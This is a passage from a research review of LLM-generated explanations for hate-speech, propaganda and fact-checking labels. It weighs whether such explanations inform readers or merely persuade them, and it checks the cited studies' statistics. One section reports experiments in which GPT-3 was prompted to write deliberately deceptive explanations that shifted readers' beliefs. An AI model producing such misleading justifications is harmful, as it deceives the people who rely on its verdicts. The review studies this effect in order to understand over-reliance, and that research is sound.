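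Training on HateCOT raised the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2's F1 by 24% on HateCheck, 26% on HateXplain and 10% on Latent Hatred. The 13-billion-parameter version's F1 rose by 28%, 119% and 10%. The two smallest models did not improve, and no model did well on the six types without further training.

These gains can't all be credited to the explanations. Nghiem and Daumé did not train a model on the same posts with labels alone, so the extra posts may have helped as much as the explanations. They also assigned a random label whenever a model gave no usable answer, so part of the gain may come from learning the required format. In their preliminary tests, changing the balance of harmless and offensive examples moved the average F1 between 0.50 and 0.64, while changing the number of explanations per post moved it only between 0.62 and 0.65.

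The most impressive result came from further training on a few examples from the test datasets. COT-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model, reached an F1 of 0.56 with 256 examples of each of the six types. The same model without HateCOT scored 0.38 after label-only training on all 2,707 examples. However, label-only training on the full data still scored higher on HateCheck (0.99 against 0.95) and HateXplain (0.72 against 0.64).

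Nghiem and Daumé also tested whether the explanations had improved. For each of three models, they took 50 posts and showed crowdworkers one explanation from before the training and one from after it. Five people judged each of the 150 pairs. Both explanations in a pair supported the same label, so the choice could not depend on which label was correct.

| Model | Votes for the trained version | Posts where it won the majority |
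|---|---|---|
| COT-T5-XL | 75.2% | 44 of 50 |
| Llama 2 7B | 56.4% | 31 of 50 |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.4% | 28 of 50 |

The result for COT-T5-XL is clear, but the majorities for the two Llama models could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12 and 0.48). The crowdworkers judged fluency, soundness and fit with the label's definition, so the test measures plausibility.

*ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison, though for propaganda. It extends the PropXplain dataset with persuasion techniques, marked passages and many more English texts. GPT-5 received the gold annotations and wrote a chain-of-thought leading to them, and Qwen2.5-7B learned to imitate it. The resulting model had a macro-F1 of 0.727 in Arabic and 0.668 in English, lower than the 0.763 and 0.735 of a Qwen2.5-7B trained on the gold annotations without any chain-of-thought.

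One possible reason is that GPT-5 already had the correct label when it wrote its reasoning. Qwen has to produce the same kind of reasoning without that label, and an early mistake can lead it to the wrong one.

Explanations may not be needed for accuracy. Versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B that could output only labels scored between 0.732 and 0.778, about the same as the best model that also gave explanations. In PropXplain, too, training on explanations made little difference to the labels. More data made a bigger difference. For a model trained only to decide whether a text is propaganda, more than quadrupling the English training set raised the score on the new test set from 0.582 to 0.711, but lowered the score on PropXplain's original test set from 0.641 to 0.593.

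### Keeping the reasoning that finds the right passages

ReCoT, the system in *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation*, does reason before it answers. Its task is to find the passages that use a given persuasion technique. It improves its reasoning by trial and error, without changing the model itself:

1. Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, reads each training article, reasons step by step about the technique and marks passages.
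2. It tries each article again, this time with the reasoning from two other articles as examples.
3. If the new passages are closer to the gold ones, the new reasoning replaces the old. Reasoning that has improved is more likely to serve as an example later.
4. After 25 rounds, ReCoT uses a few pieces of the surviving reasoning as examples for new articles.

Closeness depends on the longest common subsequence (LCS), the same shared series of words that ROUGE-L uses. For each marked passage *p*, the program finds the gold passage *g* with the best match:

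- Precision = average over *p* of max LCS(*p*, *g*) / length of *p*
- Recall = average over *g* of max LCS(*p*, *g*) / length of *g*

Suppose the gold passage is "The minister's butchers have gutted our hospitals" and the model marks only the last five of its seven words. Precision is 5/5, recall is 5/7, and F1 is 0.83. This partial credit lets the reasoning improve gradually, whereas an exact-match rule would reject most early attempts.

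The main test used 1,266 Indian news articles about two political disputes, in which annotators had marked 3,922 passages. The second dataset, PTC, is older, covers many unrelated events and is difficult for language models. According to *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (2025), GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus all did worse on it than a fine-tuned RoBERTa. The table gives average F1 for Mistral Small, with three examples in each ReCoT prompt.

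| Method | Indian news | PTC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chain-of-thought | 0.285 | 0.186 |
| One ordinary example in the prompt | 0.318 | 0.200 |
| ReCoT | 0.364 | 0.155 |
| ReCoT with reasoning from the other dataset | 0.327 | 0.185 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.412 | 0.235 |

On the Indian news, ReCoT closes more than half of the gap between plain chain-of-thought and fine-tuning, but on PTC it does worse than plain chain-of-thought. The paper's explanation is that ReCoT picks its examples at random, so they often concern a different topic from the PTC article in question. The fourth row makes this doubtful, because reasoning about Indian politics rarely matches PTC's topics, yet it worked better on PTC than reasoning about PTC's own articles.

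Other results also suggest that the refinement contributes less than it seems to. With only one piece of refined reasoning in the prompt, ReCoT scored 0.320 on the Indian news, almost the same as with one ordinary example. Picking the examples at random during the 25 rounds, without favouring reasoning that had improved, gave scores as high as 0.378. The advantage of fine-tuning also depends on the measure. ReCoT beat the fine-tuned model on the Indian news, 0.277 to 0.210, under the scoring method of the competition that popularised PTC.

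People did rate the refined reasoning higher. Across 20 examples, the share of "good" scores for clarity rose from 15% to 67%, and the share of experts' "good" scores for sticking to the right technique rose from 0% to 83%. But the experts had annotated the dataset, so they may have favoured reasoning that led to the passages they had marked.

### What the gold label lets through

Gold annotations determine which reasoning these systems learn from in one of two ways. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote HARE's explanations without seeing the gold label, and Mistral Small wrote ReCoT's reasoning without seeing the gold passages. The annotations were then used to filter what the models had written. For HateCOT and ProBel's chain-of-thought training, the larger model saw the gold label before writing.

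Using gold labels this way doesn't invalidate the detection results, because ordinary training also uses them and the models have no access to the labels of the test items. The explanations are still in doubt, because the filter checks only the final label and not the reasoning that leads to it.

Suppose a model understands 60 of 100 posts and guesses the labels of the other 40. With two possible labels, about 20 guesses will be right. The filter then keeps about 80 explanations, a quarter of which come from lucky guesses. Lucky guesses are more likely with ReCoT because it keeps the best of up to 26 attempts at each article. Its average score on the training articles can therefore only rise, so the rising curve in the paper is not evidence of better reasoning.

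One of ReCoT's own examples shows that poorly supported reasoning can score well. An article criticises a woman who shouted political slogans during a national show of thanks to health workers. The propaganda technique in question is the straw man, which means misrepresenting an opponent's position. According to the refined reasoning, one phrase "could be interpreted as" a straw man if it distorts her view. The reasoning then concludes that propaganda is present without establishing what her view was. The score still rose from 0.08 to 0.71 because the phrase was close to the gold passage.

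HARE's filter has the same limitation. GPT-3.5-Turbo called the joke about pets offensive partly because it "perpetuates a harmful stereotype about white people", whereas the annotators had named Black people as the target. The filter kept the explanation because both readings lead to the label "offensive". HARE presents this as a sign that GPT-3.5-Turbo detected something the annotators had missed. That may be right, but the filter would have kept the explanation even if it were wrong.

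When a model sees the gold label first, the label may largely determine its answer. Kmainasi and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on 300 items. The model gave exactly the right labels for 42.0% of them without help, 71.0% after reading the reference explanation and 98.3% after reading the gold label. Adding the explanation and the marked passages to the label lowered this to 93.7%. When given annotations from a different item, the model repeated the wrong label 73% of the time.

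Filtering is therefore compatible with the aim of more accurate detection, but it weakens the claim that the surviving reasoning is sound. To support that claim, researchers would need to check the reasoning separately. Showing the larger model the label is harder to defend, because the model then argues for a known answer instead of finding one.

### When reasoning helps and when it costs accuracy

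Reasoning before the label produced its largest gain on a task close to fact-checking. Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026), in *ThinknCheck*, trained a 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to decide whether a document supports a claim. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training explanations without seeing the correct labels, and Rao and colleagues kept the 24,100 of 30,400 that reached the correct label. The trained model, which writes its reasoning before its verdict, scored 78.1 on balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims), compared with 57.5 for the same model trained without reasoning.

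Reasoning probably helped, but by less than the measured difference of 20.6 points, because the model without reasoning seems unusually weak. It scored barely higher than Gemma before training (55.7), while AlignScore, an older checker with about a third as many parameters, scored 70.4. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, it scored 21.7, when a model that always gives the same answer would score 50. A result so far below chance suggests that something went wrong in its training or in how its answers were read.

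Gemma also needed the training. When Rao and colleagues asked the untrained model to reason first, its score fell from 55.7 to 51.4. They tried only one prompt, but GPT-3.5-Turbo had a similar problem in HARE's tests, where step-by-step reasoning lowered its accuracy on SBIC from 80.1% to 73.5%. By the formula above, it caught about 5 more offensive posts in every 100 but wrongly flagged 12 more harmless ones, since a model that looks for reasons why a post might offend someone will usually find one.

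Kmainasi and colleagues tested larger and newer models on propaganda, with and without reasoning. The scores are macro-F1.

| Model | Arabic, direct | Arabic, with reasoning | English, direct | English, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.595 | 0.646 | 0.663 | 0.657 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.553 | 0.505 | 0.661 | 0.673 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.516 | 0.642 | 0.616 | 0.598 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.433 | 0.577 | 0.669 | 0.625 |

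The two Qwen models gained most in Arabic, where their direct answers were no better or only slightly better than chance (0.499). In English, where all four models started higher, reasoning made little difference or lowered scores. None of the four matched the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B's scores of 0.763 and 0.735.

Results for content moderation are also uneven. In *GMP* (2026), a benchmark in which posts can break several rules at once, switching on DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning lowered its macro-F1 from 0.57 to 0.47 on one of two tasks and increased the average response time from 10 to 70 seconds. GLM-4.5 also did worse on that task with reasoning on, and the benefit on the other task was small and inconsistent. *From Triage to Impact* (2026), which covers Persian hate speech, found that the benefit of reasoning models varied by task.

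Whether reasoning before the label improves detection can depend on how many false alarms a platform will accept. In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), reasoning generally improved overall detection of unsafe text and hallucinations. But when fewer than 1% of harmless texts could be flagged, models did better without it, because long reasoning sometimes made them more confident in a wrong answer. At a rate of 1%, a platform with 10 million harmless posts a day would wrongly flag 100,000 of them, so it may need a lower rate, where reasoning does worse.

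Reasoning first therefore seems most useful for small models trained to do it, and for tasks that require comparing a claim with a document. For judgements about tone or offence, a fine-tuned model that answers directly is often as accurate and costs much less to run. A platform could let such a model choose the label and then give that label to another model to explain, but the explanation would be label-conditioned.

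### Correct labels with bad reasons

Even where training on explanations improves detection, the explanations a model generates can be wrong. HARE's paper includes a racist post that misspells the name of the philosopher Nietzsche. One of its models described him as known for his role in the Holocaust, and the other described him as a prominent figure in the American Revolution. He died in 1900 and had no part in either. Both models correctly labelled the post offensive, and the paper lists it among its "success cases".

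HARE's evidence that its explanations are better comes entirely from GPT-4's grades, with no human ratings. GPT-4 graded the explanations for 50 posts that every method had labelled correctly. HARE acknowledges that GPT-4 tends to prefer longer texts, and HARE's explanations are much longer than the ones they were compared with.

Nghiem and Daumé did use human raters and noticed that models with more accurate labels tended to get higher ratings for their explanations. But Llama 2 13B, which had the best F1 on Latent Hatred (0.66), showed no advantage in identifying whom a post attacked. Only 44.5% of Llama 2 13B's explanations on that dataset named a group that the annotators had listed as a target, as judged by GPT-4, compared with 50.5% and 51.0% for the two less accurate models. With 200 posts per model, these differences could be chance, and annotators may word a target in many ways.

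*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), an audit of medical question answering, found that a model trained on a larger model's reasoning gave more correct answers but reasoned worse. The trained model was also less committed to an answer at the start. Before it wrote any reasoning, the average probability of its eventual answer was 0.64, compared with 0.75 before the training. This is evidence against the explanation that its reasoning got worse because it was inventing reasons for an answer it had already chosen. If the same happens in hate speech or propaganda detection, a model could come to depend more on its written reasoning while that reasoning gets worse, and evidence of process faithfulness would not show that its reasons were good.

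## Whether explanations help readers judge or only persuade them

People who read a model's explanation usually don't know whether the model's label is right. An explanation that helps them judge makes them more likely to accept correct labels and less likely to accept wrong ones, whereas one that only persuades makes them more likely to accept both. In most experiments, explanations have both helped and persuaded readers to some extent. Readers who saw them generally judged more accurately than readers who saw nothing or only the model's answer, but readers who had the evidence caught more of the model's mistakes.

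The gap between readers' agreement with the model's correct answers and with its wrong ones helps to separate the two effects. It is the percentage of correct answers that readers agree with minus the percentage of wrong answers that they agree with. The gap is 100 for a perfect judge and 0 for someone who agrees with everything. An explanation that only persuades raises both percentages and leaves the gap about the same.

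### ChatGPT or Wikipedia

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to decide whether claims were true or false. The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a dataset of claims that people wrote from Wikipedia to fool others. Each participant judged 20 claims in one of five conditions, with 16 people per condition. One group saw only the claims, and the other four also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation by GPT-3.5-Turbo, two explanations arguing opposite sides, or the passages together with the single explanation. The model wrote its explanations from the same ten passages, and 78% of its verdicts were right.

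Participants judged 59% of the claims correctly without help, 73% with passages and 74% with explanations. They were also quicker with explanations, taking 1.01 minutes per claim compared with 2.53 with passages. But the results differed depending on whether GPT-3.5's verdict was right.

| What readers saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
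| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 10 |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 33 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 22 |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% | 29 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 30 |

Explanations more than doubled the gap compared with the claim alone, so they did more than persuade. But when the explanation was wrong, readers over-relied on it and got 65% of the claims wrong, which is worse than chance. Readers without any help got 51% of the same claims wrong, so the wrong explanations added only about 14 percentage points.

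Participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT. Those who caught a mistake most often noticed that the explanation contradicted itself (40.7%). For example, GPT-3.5 labelled as false the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation gave those same places of death and burial.

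Taking longer didn't reliably make people more accurate. Across all conditions, the correlation between time and accuracy was only 0.10, and among people who saw only the single explanation it was −0.54. This is a reason for caution about tools such as ClarifAI, which are meant to make people read more slowly.

Si and colleagues conclude that adding explanations to passages brings no extra benefit. However, with a model that is right 78% of the time, the accuracies in the table imply an overall accuracy of about 77% for readers given both, the highest of the five conditions. The differences from passages alone were not significant, but with 16 people per condition the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

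### When an explanation beats the passages

Explanations did better than passages when GPT-3.5 was right and worse when it was wrong, so the better choice depends on how often the model is right. If *q* is the share of correct verdicts, readers' overall accuracy is:

- Explanations: 0.87*q* + 0.35(1 − *q*)
- Passages: 0.79*q* + 0.54(1 − *q*)

The two are equal when 0.08*q* = 0.19(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 0.19/0.27. Explanations are therefore the better choice only if the model is right more than about 70% of the time.

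This calculation assumes that readers would respond to another model's right and wrong explanations as they did to GPT-3.5's, and that the other model's mistakes would fall on equally difficult claims. GPT-3.5's mistakes fell on hard claims, where the passages also helped readers less. The calculation also counts believing a falsehood as no worse than doubting a truth, and it leaves out any time that explanations save.

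The estimate is also imprecise, because the 8-point lead for explanations when GPT-3.5 was right has a standard error of about 5 points. Changing the lead by one standard error in either direction moves the break-even point to 59% or 86%.

GPT-3.5's 78% accuracy was close enough to the break-even point to produce a near tie. Without the passages, it was right only 59.5% of the time on these claims, so explanations written from memory would probably have been worse than the passages. On PolitiFact's claims, DeVerna and colleagues found that GPT-4o with web search was 77% accurate and the smaller GPT-4o mini 61%. With summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the two models reached 92% and 84%. These figures are only roughly comparable with GPT-3.5's because the verdicts are on PolitiFact's six-point scale.

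### Arguing for either label

Readers judging hate speech have no passages that would settle whether a post is hateful. For *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues took 100 tweets from HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators had labelled each post. The annotators had agreed unanimously on half of these tweets and split two to one on the other half. The researchers prompted GPT-3 to explain why each tweet was hateful, and separately to explain why it was not. They then surveyed 2,400 respondents, three for each tweet in each of eight conditions, who rated how hateful the tweet was from 1 to 5.

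Tweets with the gold label "non-hateful" scored 3.16 on average without an explanation. The average was 3.64 among people who read an explanation arguing that the tweet was hateful and 2.73 among those who read one arguing that it was not, a difference of 0.91 points on a scale with a range of 4. For tweets with the gold label "hateful", the argument that they were hateful barely changed the average (3.96 to 3.94), while the opposite argument lowered it to 3.57. Explanations also shifted crowdworkers' opinions in Huang and colleagues' 2023 study, but in the experiment described here the same model argued for both labels.

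Wang, Hee and colleagues also report that GPT-3's explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of the tweets. They counted ratings of 1 or 2 as non-hateful and 4 or 5 as hateful, and considered a tweet misclassified if the majority of three raters who saw the explanation disagreed with the majority of three others who didn't. This measure doesn't use the gold label.

One tweet said, roughly, that Twitter should ban the Nazis before worrying about what its author posts. People who saw no explanation rated it 2, 2 and 4, so the majority judged it non-hateful. GPT-3's explanation was that the tweet was hateful because it played down the severity of Nazi ideology. The three people who read this explanation rated the tweet 4, 1 and 4, so the majority judged it hateful. But they scored the explanation only 2.0 out of 5 for persuasiveness, so the result may have changed mainly because different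 people were rating the tweet.

Chance alone could produce many such changes. If each rater has an 80% chance of calling a tweet hateful, three raters reach a hateful majority with a probability of 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, and two separate groups of three disagree with a probability of 2 × 0.896 × 0.104, or about 19%. The study had no second group without explanations, which would have shown how much of the 20% was chance. The shifts in average ratings are much better evidence that the explanations persuaded people, because the ratings mostly moved toward the side that GPT-3 argued for.

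### Showing both sides

Both studies tried to reduce over-reliance with two-sided explanations. Si and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write one paragraph on why the claim was true and another on why it was false, and showed them side by side without a verdict. Compared with ordinary explanations, these raised readers' accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims that GPT-3.5 had judged wrongly, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims it had judged correctly. By the same calculation as before, two-sided explanations beat ordinary ones only if the model is right less than 60% of the time. They beat the passages only if it is right less than 25% of the time, and readers would then do better to believe the opposite of its judgement.

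In Wang, Hee and colleagues' study, tweets shown with both arguments had almost the same average ratings as tweets shown with neither: 3.14 compared with 3.16 for non-hateful tweets, and 3.97 compared with 3.96 for hateful ones. Wang, Hee and colleagues therefore recommend two-sided explanations, which do seem to undo the bias that a single argument introduces. But a moderator who sees no explanation also avoids that bias, and an unchanged average doesn't show that anyone judged the tweets better.

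Two-sided explanations also take longer to read. The version that produced the fewest misclassifications used chain-of-thought arguments and averaged 173 words, compared with 75 for the plain two-sided version. Some people who took the survey on their phones had to scroll to see everything, and 69 of the 300 raters in that condition did not scroll. The argument that the tweet was hateful came first, so these 69 may have read little else. Misclassifications fell further when Wang, Hee and colleagues excluded them. Most tweets are shorter than 75 words, and a moderator with hundreds of posts to review would probably stop reading such explanations.

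Three weaknesses of two-sided explanations could explain why they did not beat the passages. One of the two arguments is always for the wrong answer, so readers see a misleading argument about every claim, while GPT-3.5's ordinary explanations were wrong about only 22% of them. Readers also don't see the model's own verdict, which is useful because it is right 78% of the time. Finally, GPT-3.5 wrote both arguments from the passages, so it could omit relevant evidence or add facts that weren't in them.

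One false claim was that Joe Torre, a former manager of the New York Yankees, ranks third in baseball history with 2,326 wins. GPT-3.5 generated an argument against the claim that correctly ranked him fifth and an argument for it that repeated the false ranking, both citing Wikipedia. Participants who saw only the two arguments, and not the passage containing the answer, had to guess which one to believe. They most often chose the side that seemed more convincing (41.8% of cases). In another 26.9% of cases, both arguments supported the same answer because GPT-3.5 had failed to argue for the side it was given.

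### Deliberately false explanations

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, tested explanations that were wrong on purpose, whereas GPT-3.5's wrong explanations in Si and colleagues' study were unintentional. They had GPT-3 complete the sentences "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because..." for news headlines and trivia statements, and kept the best completions. The 1,192 participants each rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's feedback, and could then change their rating. About half the feedback was deceptive. Some participants received only a label, and others received a label with an explanation.

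A deceptive label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the published figures are a drop of 1.72 for the label and a further 0.72 for the explanation. These may be interaction terms, which measure how much the effect on true headlines differs from the effect on false ones. If so, the actual drops are about 1.0 and 0.4. Either way, adding the explanation misled readers further, but by less than the label alone had.

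The claim in the title, that deceptive explanations are more convincing than honest ones, has weaker support. Danry and colleagues measured how far people moved from their first rating, and honest explanations often leave less room to move. Someone who first rates a true headline 4 can raise that rating by only one point after an honest explanation but can lower it by three after a deceptive one. A fair comparison would need people whose first rating was in the middle of the scale.

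At least one of the trivia statements is also labelled incorrectly. Danry and colleagues list "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and classify an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so participants who believed the "deceptive" explanation were right. The later conference paper, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), reports results only for the 589 people who rated headlines, so this error does not affect it.

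Participants did resist some bad arguments. Among those who saw deceptive explanations, belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the conclusion did not follow from the reasons given. People who were more inclined to think twice, as measured with trick questions, were not significantly less likely to be misled. People who called themselves knowledgeable about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as the reason, but participants rated their knowledge after reading the explanation, which may have made them feel better informed.

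### Sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations together with links to sources. Their 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with help from "Theta", an invented chatbot whose explanations came from GPT-4o. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. For each question, fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly.

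| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −5 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3 |

The gaps are negative because the questions chosen tended to have wrong answers that sounded more plausible than the right ones. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, but more with the right ones. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, so they did more to help people judge.

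The break-even points are close to those in Si and colleagues' study, which compared explanations with passages rather than sources. Explanations alone beat sources alone if the model is right more than about 75% of the time, compared with 70% in the earlier study. Explanations and sources together beat sources alone if the model is right more than 57% of the time, compared with 58%. Some of this agreement must be luck, because the earlier study had small samples. Still, both results suggest that even a moderately accurate model should show its evidence and an explanation together.

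Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and participants opened at least one link in only about a quarter of the cases where they could have. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source gave the right answer more often than those who didn't (37.0% compared with 24.2%), but they were still wrong most of the time. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so opening the sources may not explain the whole difference.

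Contradictions in the explanations helped some readers reject wrong answers, but most readers still accepted them. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. For example, asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta answered yes but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not. Because only three explanations contradicted themselves, the difference may partly reflect the questions.

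More people read the evidence when it was easier to reach. In Warren and colleagues' 2026 experiment, the evidence opened on the same page, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Participants could use the model's verdict or do more research. Those who saw an explanation of the verdict used 76.1% of the correct verdicts and 39.5% of the wrong ones, compared with 72.8% and 35.5% for those who saw none. Neither difference between the groups was significant, and the gap between correct and wrong verdicts was about 37 percentage points in both, so there is no sign that explanations increased over-reliance.

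Explanations did reduce how much people read. In the group with verdict explanations, 57% opened all the documents, against 83% in the group without. Sun, who worked on the study, adds that participants often used the evidence to recognise persuasive but misleading explanations. Participants could also choose to do more research, which made it easy to be cautious. Readers who have to decide at once whether to share a post can't do that, so over-reliance may be higher in everyday use.

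Outside evidence matters less if the item contains everything needed to check the explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, and a model that answered 60% of them correctly. Participants who saw only the model's answer agreed with 62.5% of its correct answers and recovered from 27.5% of its mistakes. With explanations, they agreed with 89.2% of its correct answers and recovered from 47.5% of its mistakes. Readers may be able to check explanations of propaganda in a similar way, at least for simple techniques, because they can see whether a word such as "butchers" is in the passage. In fact-checking, the decisive fact is usually outside the item. *Justified or Just Convincing?* found that rewriting justifications with external information made it easier to tell right answers from wrong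 ones.

### Two-sided explanations in 2026

A study from May 2026 is more favourable to two-sided explanations. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were meant to be too hard for the participants to solve themselves. Each of five groups had 25 people, who judged eight answers each, half of them wrong. False trust is the share of the answers people accepted that were in fact wrong:

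false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 | 43.9% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 | 41.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 | 40.9% |

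Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations and full reasoning persuade without informing, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this. People accepted wrong answers most often when they saw no explanation. All four kinds of explanation reduced this and widened the gap between how often people accepted right and wrong answers. Full reasoning did about as well as two-sided explanations. People accepted wrong answers least often with two-sided explanations, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. The 7-point difference from the group without explanations has a standard error of about 7 points, so it could easily be chance.

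The participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations but only 56.5% of the full reasoning texts. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written the one-sided explanations afterwards, so these ratings are a poor guide to how faithfully an explanation describes the process that produced the answer.

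Longer debates have had a clearer effect. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific developments, such as the safety of mirror life. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read the debate (p = 0.028). When people instead questioned a single copy that argued for one answer, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise was not significant (p = 1.0).

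The single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 50%. Palod and colleagues also fixed the model's accuracy at 50%. By Si and colleagues' figures, two-sided explanations are the better choice whenever the model is right less than 60% of the time, so both 2026 studies tested them under conditions where they should do better. The results are relevant to questions that a model gets right only half the time, but they don't show that readers should see both sides when it is right 90% of the time.

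A debate can also contain better evidence than two paragraphs written from the same passages. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two copies of GPT-4o debated factual claims, citing reference sources, and readers could question either side. Such questioning could have helped with the Joe Torre claim, because a reader could have asked where the two rankings came from. But even a debate like Carro and colleagues', at up to 600 words, takes much longer to read than most explanations.

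### What more accurate models change

If a model were right 95% of the time and people responded to it as they did to GPT-3.5, they would be right about 84% of the time with explanations and 78% with passages. But they would be right 95% of the time if they simply accepted every verdict. Even in 2023, readers of GPT-3.5's explanations were slightly less accurate than GPT-3.5 itself (74% against 78%). With the more accurate model, readers of explanations would make about 16 mistakes per 100 claims, 12 of them by rejecting a correct verdict.

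People would probably trust a better model more, which would reduce these mistakes but make the remaining wrong verdicts harder to catch. They might also notice fewer errors if newer models contradict themselves less often. Even so, the total harm from honest mistakes should fall. GPT-3.5 was wrong about 22% of the claims and readers accepted 65% of those errors, so it misled them about 14% of the time. A model that is right 95% of the time would mislead them 5% of the time even if they never caught an error.

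General warnings are unlikely to solve the problem of the remaining errors. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested three ways of making 400 people more careful with GPT-4o's advice: a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and hints in place of a direct answer. All three reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people less willing to take any advice, including good advice. Only the disclaimer improved decisions about when to rely on GPT-4o, and only on LSAT questions, not when estimating the number of beans in a jar. A warning about a particular verdict, for example when the search has found little evidence, might work better than the same warning on every answer.

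A model's accuracy doesn't protect readers from someone who uses it to deceive them. In Danry and colleagues' study, the prompt had already determined the answer, so GPT-3 didn't have to check it. A more capable model given the same prompt could avoid the logical gaps that made some of GPT-3's arguments less convincing, and readers would then need evidence from another source.

For hate speech, the meaning of 95% accuracy is also less clear, because the gold label is a majority vote and a model could match it perfectly while many reasonable people disagreed. If a moderator handling an appeal follows a persuasive explanation of a disputed post, the person who wrote the post gets no real second opinion. A platform could have the moderator record a decision before reading the explanation, so that the explanation can't hide a disagreement by changing the moderator's mind.
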